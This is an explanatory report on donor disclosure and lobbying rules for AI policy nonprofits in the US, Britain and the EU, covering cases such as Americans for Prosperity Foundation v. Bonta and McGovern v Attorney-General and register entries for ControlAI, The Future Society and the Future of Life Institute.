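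*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to donors who could not show any threat. California had required charities to send the attorney general their unredacted Schedule Bs, to help detect fraud, it said. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative charity tied to the Koch family, challenged the requirement. Evidence at trial showed that the state had hardly ever used the forms to begin an investigation and had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for all charities by six votes to three, holding that a state must fit its demand closely to its purpose even if many donors would not mind. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Court had thrown out the whole rule without evidence that most donors faced any risk.

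Both cases concerned government demands, but the principle also matters in private lawsuits because courts enforce subpoenas. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the campaign against same-sex marriage did not have to give its internal messages to its opponents in a lawsuit. Parties seeking such material must show that it is highly relevant and not available elsewhere. OpenAI would have struggled to show this for every conversation Encode had about SB 53.

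The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept disclosure where money goes to elections or lobbyists. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld an earlier federal lobbying law because Congress wanted to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". Disclosures under the current law show fairly well who is hired and how much money is involved, but hardly anything about who provides it.

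### Whether AI groups should name their donors

The argument for naming donors is that they may have conflicts of interest, and O'Leary's question about shares in competitors was fair. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic would have to obey the same safety laws, so these investments do not show that their giving is self-interested. A legislator might still want to know about the investments before relying on a group that either man supports.

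The argument applies at least as strongly to industry money. According to Wilkins, OpenAI backed a child-safety coalition whose emails to other nonprofits did not mention the company. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) tied to the industry's main super PAC network. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI and the network both denied it, and outsiders cannot tell who is right because the group does not have to name its donors.

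Secrecy about donors also encourages bad guesses. OpenAI based a theory on a street name, and the Examiner inferred the Secure AI Project's politics from its leaders' previous jobs. A published list of large donors would have quickly answered both.

The argument against naming donors is that they could face retaliation, and OpenAI's conduct supports it. If a company will send legal demands to a one-person nonprofit, the company's employees have reason to fear being identified as that nonprofit's supporters. Employees of AI companies are among the most likely donors to AI safety groups and have the most to lose. A donor who owns a business might also worry if an insurer refuses to cover a group because of a lawsuit.

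Some defenders of privacy add that people should judge an argument on its merits, whoever paid for it. This point is weaker, because congressional staff rarely have time to check a technical claim about AI and so depend on knowing whose claim it is.

The strongest argument for disclosure is conflicts of interest, which matter most for companies and for people who supply a large part of a group's budget. The strongest argument against it is fear of retaliation, which is most serious for employees who give a few thousand dollars. Requiring groups to disclose anyone who provides more than a tenth of their income would separate these donors fairly well, and the European Union's lobbying register has a similar rule. The rule would also need a minimum of perhaps $50,000 to protect employees who give to small groups. A tenth of the Midas Project's income was less than $7,500, which a single engineer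 could easily give.

A US version would probably have to apply only to organizations that lobby above a threshold, because a rule for all nonprofits would resemble the one the Supreme Court struck down in 2021. A rule limited to lobbying could draw on *Harriss*.

### What groups disclose voluntarily

Without such a rule, groups vary widely in what they disclose. Encode names several foundations among its supporters, though Kwon considered that disclosure incomplete. The Future of Life Institute publishes accounts showing that it depends on one related foundation. The Secure AI Project does not name its donors, and Public First Action will not discuss its own.

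Funders sometimes disclose donations that recipients do not. Open Philanthropy published its $3 million recommendation for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024, and Anthropic announced both of its gifts to Public First Action. But donors decide what to disclose and when. The restriction on Anthropic's first gift, for example, stayed private for two months.

A group that wants to keep its donors private could still publish a narrower statement, for example that no AI company, and nobody who owns more than $1 million of shares in one, provides over 5 percent of its income. Encode made a similar statement when it denied that Musk funded it, but OpenAI had no reason to take its word for it. An outside accountant could confirm such a claim by checking the donor list that a 501(c)(4) already has to keep for the IRS, without releasing any names.

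## ControlAI and the rules in Britain and the European Union

ControlAI is a London group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It lobbies in Britain, the United States and Germany. Britain does not limit how much a charity spends on lobbying, but it refuses charity status to any group that exists to change the law. Germany and the European Union require lobbying groups to name their large donors, while US law does not.

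### A British company with an American arm

ControlAI's British organization is a private company limited by guarantee, according to ControlAI's *About Us*. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. Many British nonprofits that are not charities take this form. ControlAI's American organization is a 501(c)(4). ControlAI has drafted bills for both countries. According to *Andrea Miotti*, ControlAI's profile of its founder, more than 100 lawmakers support its British campaign.

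The group's first American lobbying covered a narrower subject. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists three House bills on deepfakes and other AI imitations of real people, and two lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress.

ControlAI's website lists its staff but not its donors, and small British companies do not have to name donors in the accounts they file. The best public evidence about its money comes from Germany, where its American arm joined the lobbying register in January 2026. The arm's entry reports total gifts of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025 (German Bundestag, 2026). One donor, Secure Future Research, gave at least nine-tenths of that, with no conditions on its use.

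Secure Future Research Ltd, a London company whose contact person is Andrea Miotti, has registered to lobby in Washington with ControlAI's American arm as its client. It is probably ControlAI's British company or closely related to it. Anyone tracing the American arm's money through the German register can therefore follow it to the British company but can't learn who funded that company. The American arm can spend this money on lobbying Congress, but the US ban on foreign money in elections would prevent it from spending the money on campaign advertisements.

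ControlAI's work in Germany is new. Its entry lists no lobbying costs or staff for 2025, and Miotti is the only lobbyist named. In March 2026 a consultant registered to brief German politicians on existential risk from AI for ControlAI's American arm, according to the German Bundestag's *Amir Benjamin Balde* (2026). But in its own entry, last changed in November 2026, ControlAI describes all its lobbying as its own work. The contract may have ended by then, or one of the entries may be incomplete.

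The Ada Lovelace Institute, another London organization that works on AI policy, is instead part of the Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity that the carmaker William Morris founded in 1943. The Foundation's purposes include advancing education and social well-being. The institute studies how AI affects people and has called for Britain to pass AI laws. Its staff may brief the same members of Parliament (MPs) as ControlAI's and ask for legislation, but getting a law passed is not the Foundation's purpose.

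### Amnesty's trust and the rule against political purposes

A British charity's purposes must all be charitable, and political purposes do not count as charitable. In the leading case, Amnesty International set up a trust in November 1977 for the parts of its work that its advisers thought charitable. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, refused to register the trust, and Amnesty went to court, according to *Quot Homines Tot Sententiae or Universal Human Rights*, a journal note on the case.

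In *McGovern v Attorney-General*, Mr Justice Slade agreed with the Commission. He accepted that relieving human suffering could be charitable and that research into human rights could be too. The trust failed because it also aimed to get prisoners of conscience released and torture abolished, which meant changing the laws and decisions of foreign governments. Slade listed five kinds of political purpose:

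- furthering the interests of a political party;
- changing British law;
- changing the law of another country;
- reversing a policy or decision of the British authorities;
- reversing a policy or decision of a foreign government.

Amnesty could have registered a trust that did only research. It now works in Britain through a charity and a separate campaigning company, much like an American paired structure.

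In a case about an animal welfare group, Lewison (2008) weighed the different reasons judges have given for the rule. An older view, which Slade shared, was that a court cannot tell whether a new law would benefit the public. Lewison found this too dogmatic, because in 1947 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had weighed the arguments for and against banning experiments on live animals and decided that a ban would harm the public. Other judges had reasoned that a court must assume the law is right as it stands. Lewison was most persuaded by the argument that it is for Parliament, not the courts, to judge whether a law should change.

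Lord Porter dissented in the 1947 case. In a passage quoted in Courts of New Zealand's *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking*, he objected that the campaign against slavery would count as charitable only until its supporters asked for a change in the law. He said this was "to neglect substance for form". The objection is strong for AI safety, because a group that tries to prevent a disaster by asking companies to be careful may be a charity, but may not be one if it asks Parliament for a ban instead.

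The boundary between charitable and political purposes can move. The Charity Commission now accepts the promotion of human rights as a charitable purpose. In 2013 it refused to register the Human Dignity Trust, which supports court challenges to laws against homosexuality abroad, partly because it thought the trust wanted to change foreign law. The First-tier Tribunal (2014) ordered the Commission to register the trust, distinguishing between asking a court to enforce rights already in a country's constitution and campaigning for a new law.

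### How much a British charity may lobby

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* separates "campaigning", such as raising awareness or pressing for existing laws to be enforced, from "political activity", which means trying to secure or prevent a change in law or public policy. A charity may campaign without limit to further its purposes. It may also engage in political activity, as long as this supports its purposes and does not become its "continuing and sole activity".

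The guidance sets no percentage or monetary limit. In one of its examples, a charity that exists to preserve an English village learns that the local council is about to approve a large development. The trustees may put all the charity's resources into opposing it, even without knowing how long the campaign will last, provided they have weighed the alternatives and keep reviewing the decision.

Unlike the American formula, which caps lobbying spending at $1 million a year, the British rules would let a charity of any size spend most of a year's budget on getting an AI bill through Parliament. Its trustees would need reasonable grounds to think that the bill would further the charity's purposes and that the campaign had a realistic chance of success.

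British rules also give charities more freedom in how they lobby. A charity can back or oppose a bill, brief MPs for a debate and ask its supporters to write to them, with no separate limit for appeals to the public. It can also publish how individual MPs voted to try to change those MPs' minds. Pressing a private company does not count as political activity, so a charity could run a permanent campaign asking AI developers to publish their safety tests.

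As in the United States, charities may not support a party or candidate. They may endorse a particular policy of a party, but regularly meeting politicians from only one side would worry the regulator.

In practice, caution has limited charities' campaigning more than the law has, and the Charity Commission rewrote its guidance partly because it found charities censoring themselves. Its blog post *Charities and campaigning reflections ahead of the Senedd and local elections* (February 2026) acknowledged growing hostility toward people who work in charities and promised to "stand by the right of charities to campaign". But the standard is vague, and a less friendly regulator could read "continuing and sole activity" more strictly. Worry about a similarly vague standard led Congress to offer American charities a formula in 1976.

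### Could a campaign to ban superintelligence be a charity?

The group in Lewison's case, the Performing and Captive Animals Defence League, is a close parallel to ControlAI. Its founders believed that nobody could train a performing animal without cruelty, so only a ban would do. ControlAI similarly wants a ban because, it argues, nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people. Preventing cruelty to animals is a charitable purpose, but Lewison found that the League was not a charity because one of its significant purposes was to obtain a new law. The League had claimed that its bills would only enforce an existing act of 1911, but he rejected this because a complete ban would go further than the act.

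Suppose ControlAI applied to the Commission with the stated purpose of "securing a ban on superintelligence". On Lewison's reasoning, it would fail at once.

Its lawyers might instead describe its purpose as "protecting human life by preventing the development of superintelligence", since saving lives is a charitable purpose. The Commission's guidance gives a very similar example, a group set up to protect life by preventing all abortions. The Commission would refuse that group's application because only a change in the law could achieve its purpose. ControlAI could reply that AI companies might agree to stop without a law, and that persuading companies is not political. But the Commission also looks at how a group works, and ControlAI drafts bills and recruits lawmakers.

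The Commission would also have to decide whether a ban would benefit the public. In 1947 the House of Lords thought that the loss to medical research outweighed the animals' suffering. Developers of advanced AI also promise medical advances, while ControlAI thinks the technology could cause human extinction. If the Commission took either side, it would be settling the political question that the rule leaves to Parliament.

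A third wording, "advancing public education about the risks of advanced AI", would have a much better chance. The group would have to do real educational work and give people enough of the evidence to form their own opinions. If it then decided that a ban would serve its purpose, it could campaign for one, and even spend most of its money on the campaign for a time, while its other work continued. Under the guidance, the Commission would similarly refuse a group that exists to stop a new runway but accept an environmental charity that opposes the runway among other things.

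As a result, two organizations can send the same letter to the same MP, but only the one with broader aims can be a charity. This favors established institutions such as the Nuffield Foundation over new groups with a single demand. The rationale is that a charity with other ways to pursue its purpose can drop a bill that turns out badly, while a group that exists only to pass that bill cannot.

American law also has a purpose test, alongside its better-known spending limits. Under Treasury regulations, a group cannot be a 501(c)(3) if only legislation can achieve its main objective and it campaigns for that legislation. PauseAI US still obtained charity status, perhaps because companies could in theory halt AI development voluntarily and the group does other work.

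| Legal form | May it exist to change a law? | How much may it lobby? | May it back candidates? | Tax relief for donors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British charity | No | No fixed limit, if the lobbying serves its purposes and is not its sole continuing activity | No | Yes |
| British non-charitable company | Yes | No limit | Yes, within spending limits | No |
| US charity | No, if only legislation can achieve its main aim | Up to a dollar limit, or less than a "substantial part" | No | Yes |
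| US 501(c)(4) | Yes | No limit | Yes, if this is not its primary activity | No |

### What ControlAI's donors give up

British tax relief on gifts to charities works mainly through Gift Aid. If a taxpayer gives £80 to a charity, the charity claims another £20 from the government. Donors who pay more than the basic 20 percent rate can claim the difference for themselves.

Suppose a donor who pays the top rate of 45 percent gives £80,000 to an AI education charity. The charity claims £20,000 and has £100,000 to spend. The donor claims back 25 percent of that £100,000, which leaves her £55,000 worse off. If she gives £55,000 to ControlAI instead, ControlAI has £55,000 to spend. To justify her choice, a pound spent by ControlAI has to do about 1.8 times as much good as a pound spent by the charity. The figure is about 1.5 for a cash gift by a top-bracket American donor. For a British donor on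 the basic rate it is 1.25, so small donors lose much less.

A very large gift to a company can also incur inheritance tax during the donor's life, though gifts to charities are free of it. If the company pays the tax, the rate is 20 percent on whatever exceeds £325,000 in seven years, so it could owe £135,000 on a single gift of £1 million. Regular gifts that a donor makes out of surplus income are exempt. In the United States, Congress has exempted gifts to 501(c)(4)s from gift tax.

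A company also pays corporation tax on interest and trading profits, while charities are largely exempt. Charitable foundations can give it money only for charitable work, such as a public lecture series, and must make sure that it spends the money that way. An American 501(c)(4) that takes a supervised grant from Good Ventures is in a similar position.

In return, ControlAI can make the ban its only purpose, campaign for it for as long as it likes and endorse politicians who agree. It could also set up an associated charity for its research and teaching, which the Commission's guidance describes as a legitimate option. That would restore Gift Aid for part of its work, but the two organizations would need separate accounts and boards, as American pairs do.

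Staying outside charity law also changes what happens to a group's money. By the time of Lewison's judgment, the League had one surviving member, an elderly widow, and owned a house worth £675,000 and investments worth £1.77 million. A charity would have had to pass all of this to a similar cause, but the League was not a charity, so the judge ruled that the assets belonged to her. She wanted to give everything to an animal charity, but no law obliged her to. A donor to a non-charitable company should therefore read its articles of association to see who receives its assets if it closes.

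### The Lobbying Act of 2014

Most of ControlAI's contact with British politicians is outside the country's lobbying register. The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014, usually called the Lobbying Act, created a register of consultant lobbyists. The register covers VAT-registered businesses that clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments. Staff who lobby for their own employer do not have to register, and the register does not cover contact with MPs who are not ministers, special advisers or junior officials.

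ControlAI's own policy adviser could meet the science minister every week without anyone having to register. If ControlAI hired a VAT-registered consultancy to attend the same meetings, the consultancy would have to list ControlAI as a client, but not disclose the fee. Some of this contact becomes public anyway, because government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings. ControlAI's work with more than 100 lawmakers does not appear in the register, whereas comparable work in Washington could require a group to report its spending every quarter.

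The same act tightened the rules on what groups other than political parties may spend before elections. In the year before a general election, the rules cover public campaigning that people could reasonably see as intended to influence votes, even if the group doesn't name a party. An advertisement that asks people to vote for candidates who support a ban on superintelligence would count.

A group must register with the Electoral Commission, which enforces election finance law, once it spends more than £10,000 on election campaigning across the United Kingdom. It must report its spending and donations if it spends more than £20,000 in England or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. At the 2024 general election, a registered group could spend about £760,000 in total and about £17,500 on any one constituency. Without a candidate's authorization, it could spend only £700 urging people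 to vote for or against a particular candidate. These limits would prohibit the millions in super PAC advertising seen in the New York primary that Alex Bores lost.

ControlAI also cannot advertise its message on television or radio, because British law bans political advertising there, including advertisements that call for a change in the law.

The same election rules apply to charities. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that a charity that follows charity law may still have to register as a non-party campaigner if its material suggests that particular candidates support or oppose its policies. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Charities and political campaigning* says the Commission updated its guidance in 2022 because of that year's Elections Act, which lowered the spending threshold for registration.

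The government announced further reforms in July 2025 and put them in a Representation of the People Bill in February 2026. The reforms would make recipients of political donations check more carefully where they come from and raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. They concern elections and would not bring in-house lobbyists into the consultant register.

### The EU Transparency Register

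The EU's register covers many more people than Britain's. A group is eligible to register if it tries to influence EU law or policy, whatever its legal form, location or size. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* count meetings, public campaigns, open letters, position papers and commissioned research as attempts to influence. Even a group with one person who spends a tenth of her time on EU policy should register.

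Registration is officially voluntary, but an unregistered group has limited access to EU institutions. Members of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists. A group also has to register before it can speak at a European Parliament committee hearing, get a long-term pass to the building or take part in the Parliament's cross-party groups. An expert does not need to register to answer an official's specific request for information.

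A nonprofit that represents no commercial interest must declare its total budget, its main types of funding and every donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of the budget. An organization with a budget of €100,000 must therefore name the donor of a €15,000 gift, but one with a budget of €1 million need not. A new organization can postpone the full declaration for up to 24 months.

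This rule would require Public First Action to name its largest donors, but it would also require a very small watchdog to name an engineer who gave it €12,000.

The penalties affect a group's access and reputation, and there are no fines. The register's secretariat checks new entries, and anyone can complain that a group has broken the code of conduct. After an investigation, the secretariat can remove the group, publish the decision and bar it from registering again for between 20 working days and two years. The group can ask for a review and then go to the EU's Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman. A group that misses its annual update is suspended, and the system removes it if it takes no action within another 15 working days.

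Two years without meetings in Brussels could be worse for a lobbying group than a fine, but the threat is much weaker for a group that works mainly through the public or lower-level officials. LobbyFacts, a website run by groups that monitor corporate lobbying, calls for a legally binding register with effective sanctions for false data, and for the Commission to publish its lower-level officials' meetings with lobbyists.

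Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (May 2026) found that only slightly more than half of the members of the European Parliament recorded their meetings in a way that outsiders could match to the register.

### What the entries reveal

The Future Society, a US charity that works on AI governance, has been in the EU register since 2018. Its entry for 2023, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), lists a budget of €1,990,992.

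| Donor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

These five supplied about 96 percent of the money. The last one gave less than a tenth, so The Future Society was not required to name it but did. Such a list contains most of the information OpenAI sought from the groups it subpoenaed. However, it may not show who chose the recipient, because the Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds for many people.

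The entry lists four lobbyists whose time adds up to two full-time jobs. It also lists seven high-level Commission meetings, two of which look like duplicates. Five concerned the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and four of those were with the same official, Werner Stengg. Two took place in late November 2023, shortly before negotiators agreed on the law. This was good access for such a small lobbying team. The entry doesn't show what ControlAI asked for or whether it changed anything.

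As a US charity, The Future Society also has to keep its Brussels work within US lobbying limits. The IRS treats foreign laws as legislation, so asking officials to change the text of the AI Act would probably count as lobbying.

The Future of Life Institute is in the EU register too. Its *About us*, on a website it runs about the AI Act, lists its European priorities as beneficial AI and regulation of autonomous weapons. Its German entry, the German Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), has more recent figures. It puts gifts for 2025 at about €38.5 million and confirms that nearly all of this came from the Lightcone Foundation. The entry lists three people who lobby in Germany and one specific aim, a treaty on autonomous weapons.

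The same entry lists the cost of the institute's German lobbying as zero and its lobbying staff as 0.00 full-time jobs, yet it also describes occasional events and direct meetings with members of the Bundestag. The work may have been small enough to round down, but the entry gives almost no information about how much lobbying the institute did. The EU register can instead overstate nonprofits' lobbying, because since September 2021 nonprofits have declared their total budgets there and companies their lobbying costs. LobbyFacts complains that this makes the two impossible to compare.

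The EU and German registers therefore give better information about who funds a group than about what it spends on lobbying, while American reports give better information about the spending. A researcher who wanted both for the Future of Life Institute would have to combine its German register entry with its US tax return.

### Lobbying for foreign governments

In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying funded by governments outside the EU. Anyone paid by such a government to influence policy in the EU would have to join a national register and disclose the money. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on a text before it could become law. Many nonprofits opposed the proposal. Several governments have used laws on "foreign agents" to discredit critics, and the nonprofits feared that a special register would attach the same label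 to any group with money from abroad.

The proposal concerned lobbying paid for by governments, not by private donors. A London company funds ControlAI's American arm and an American foundation funds the Future of Life Institute, but neither arrangement would require registration under the proposal. A think tank would be covered if the British government paid it €200,000 to persuade members of the European Parliament to adopt British standards for testing AI models.
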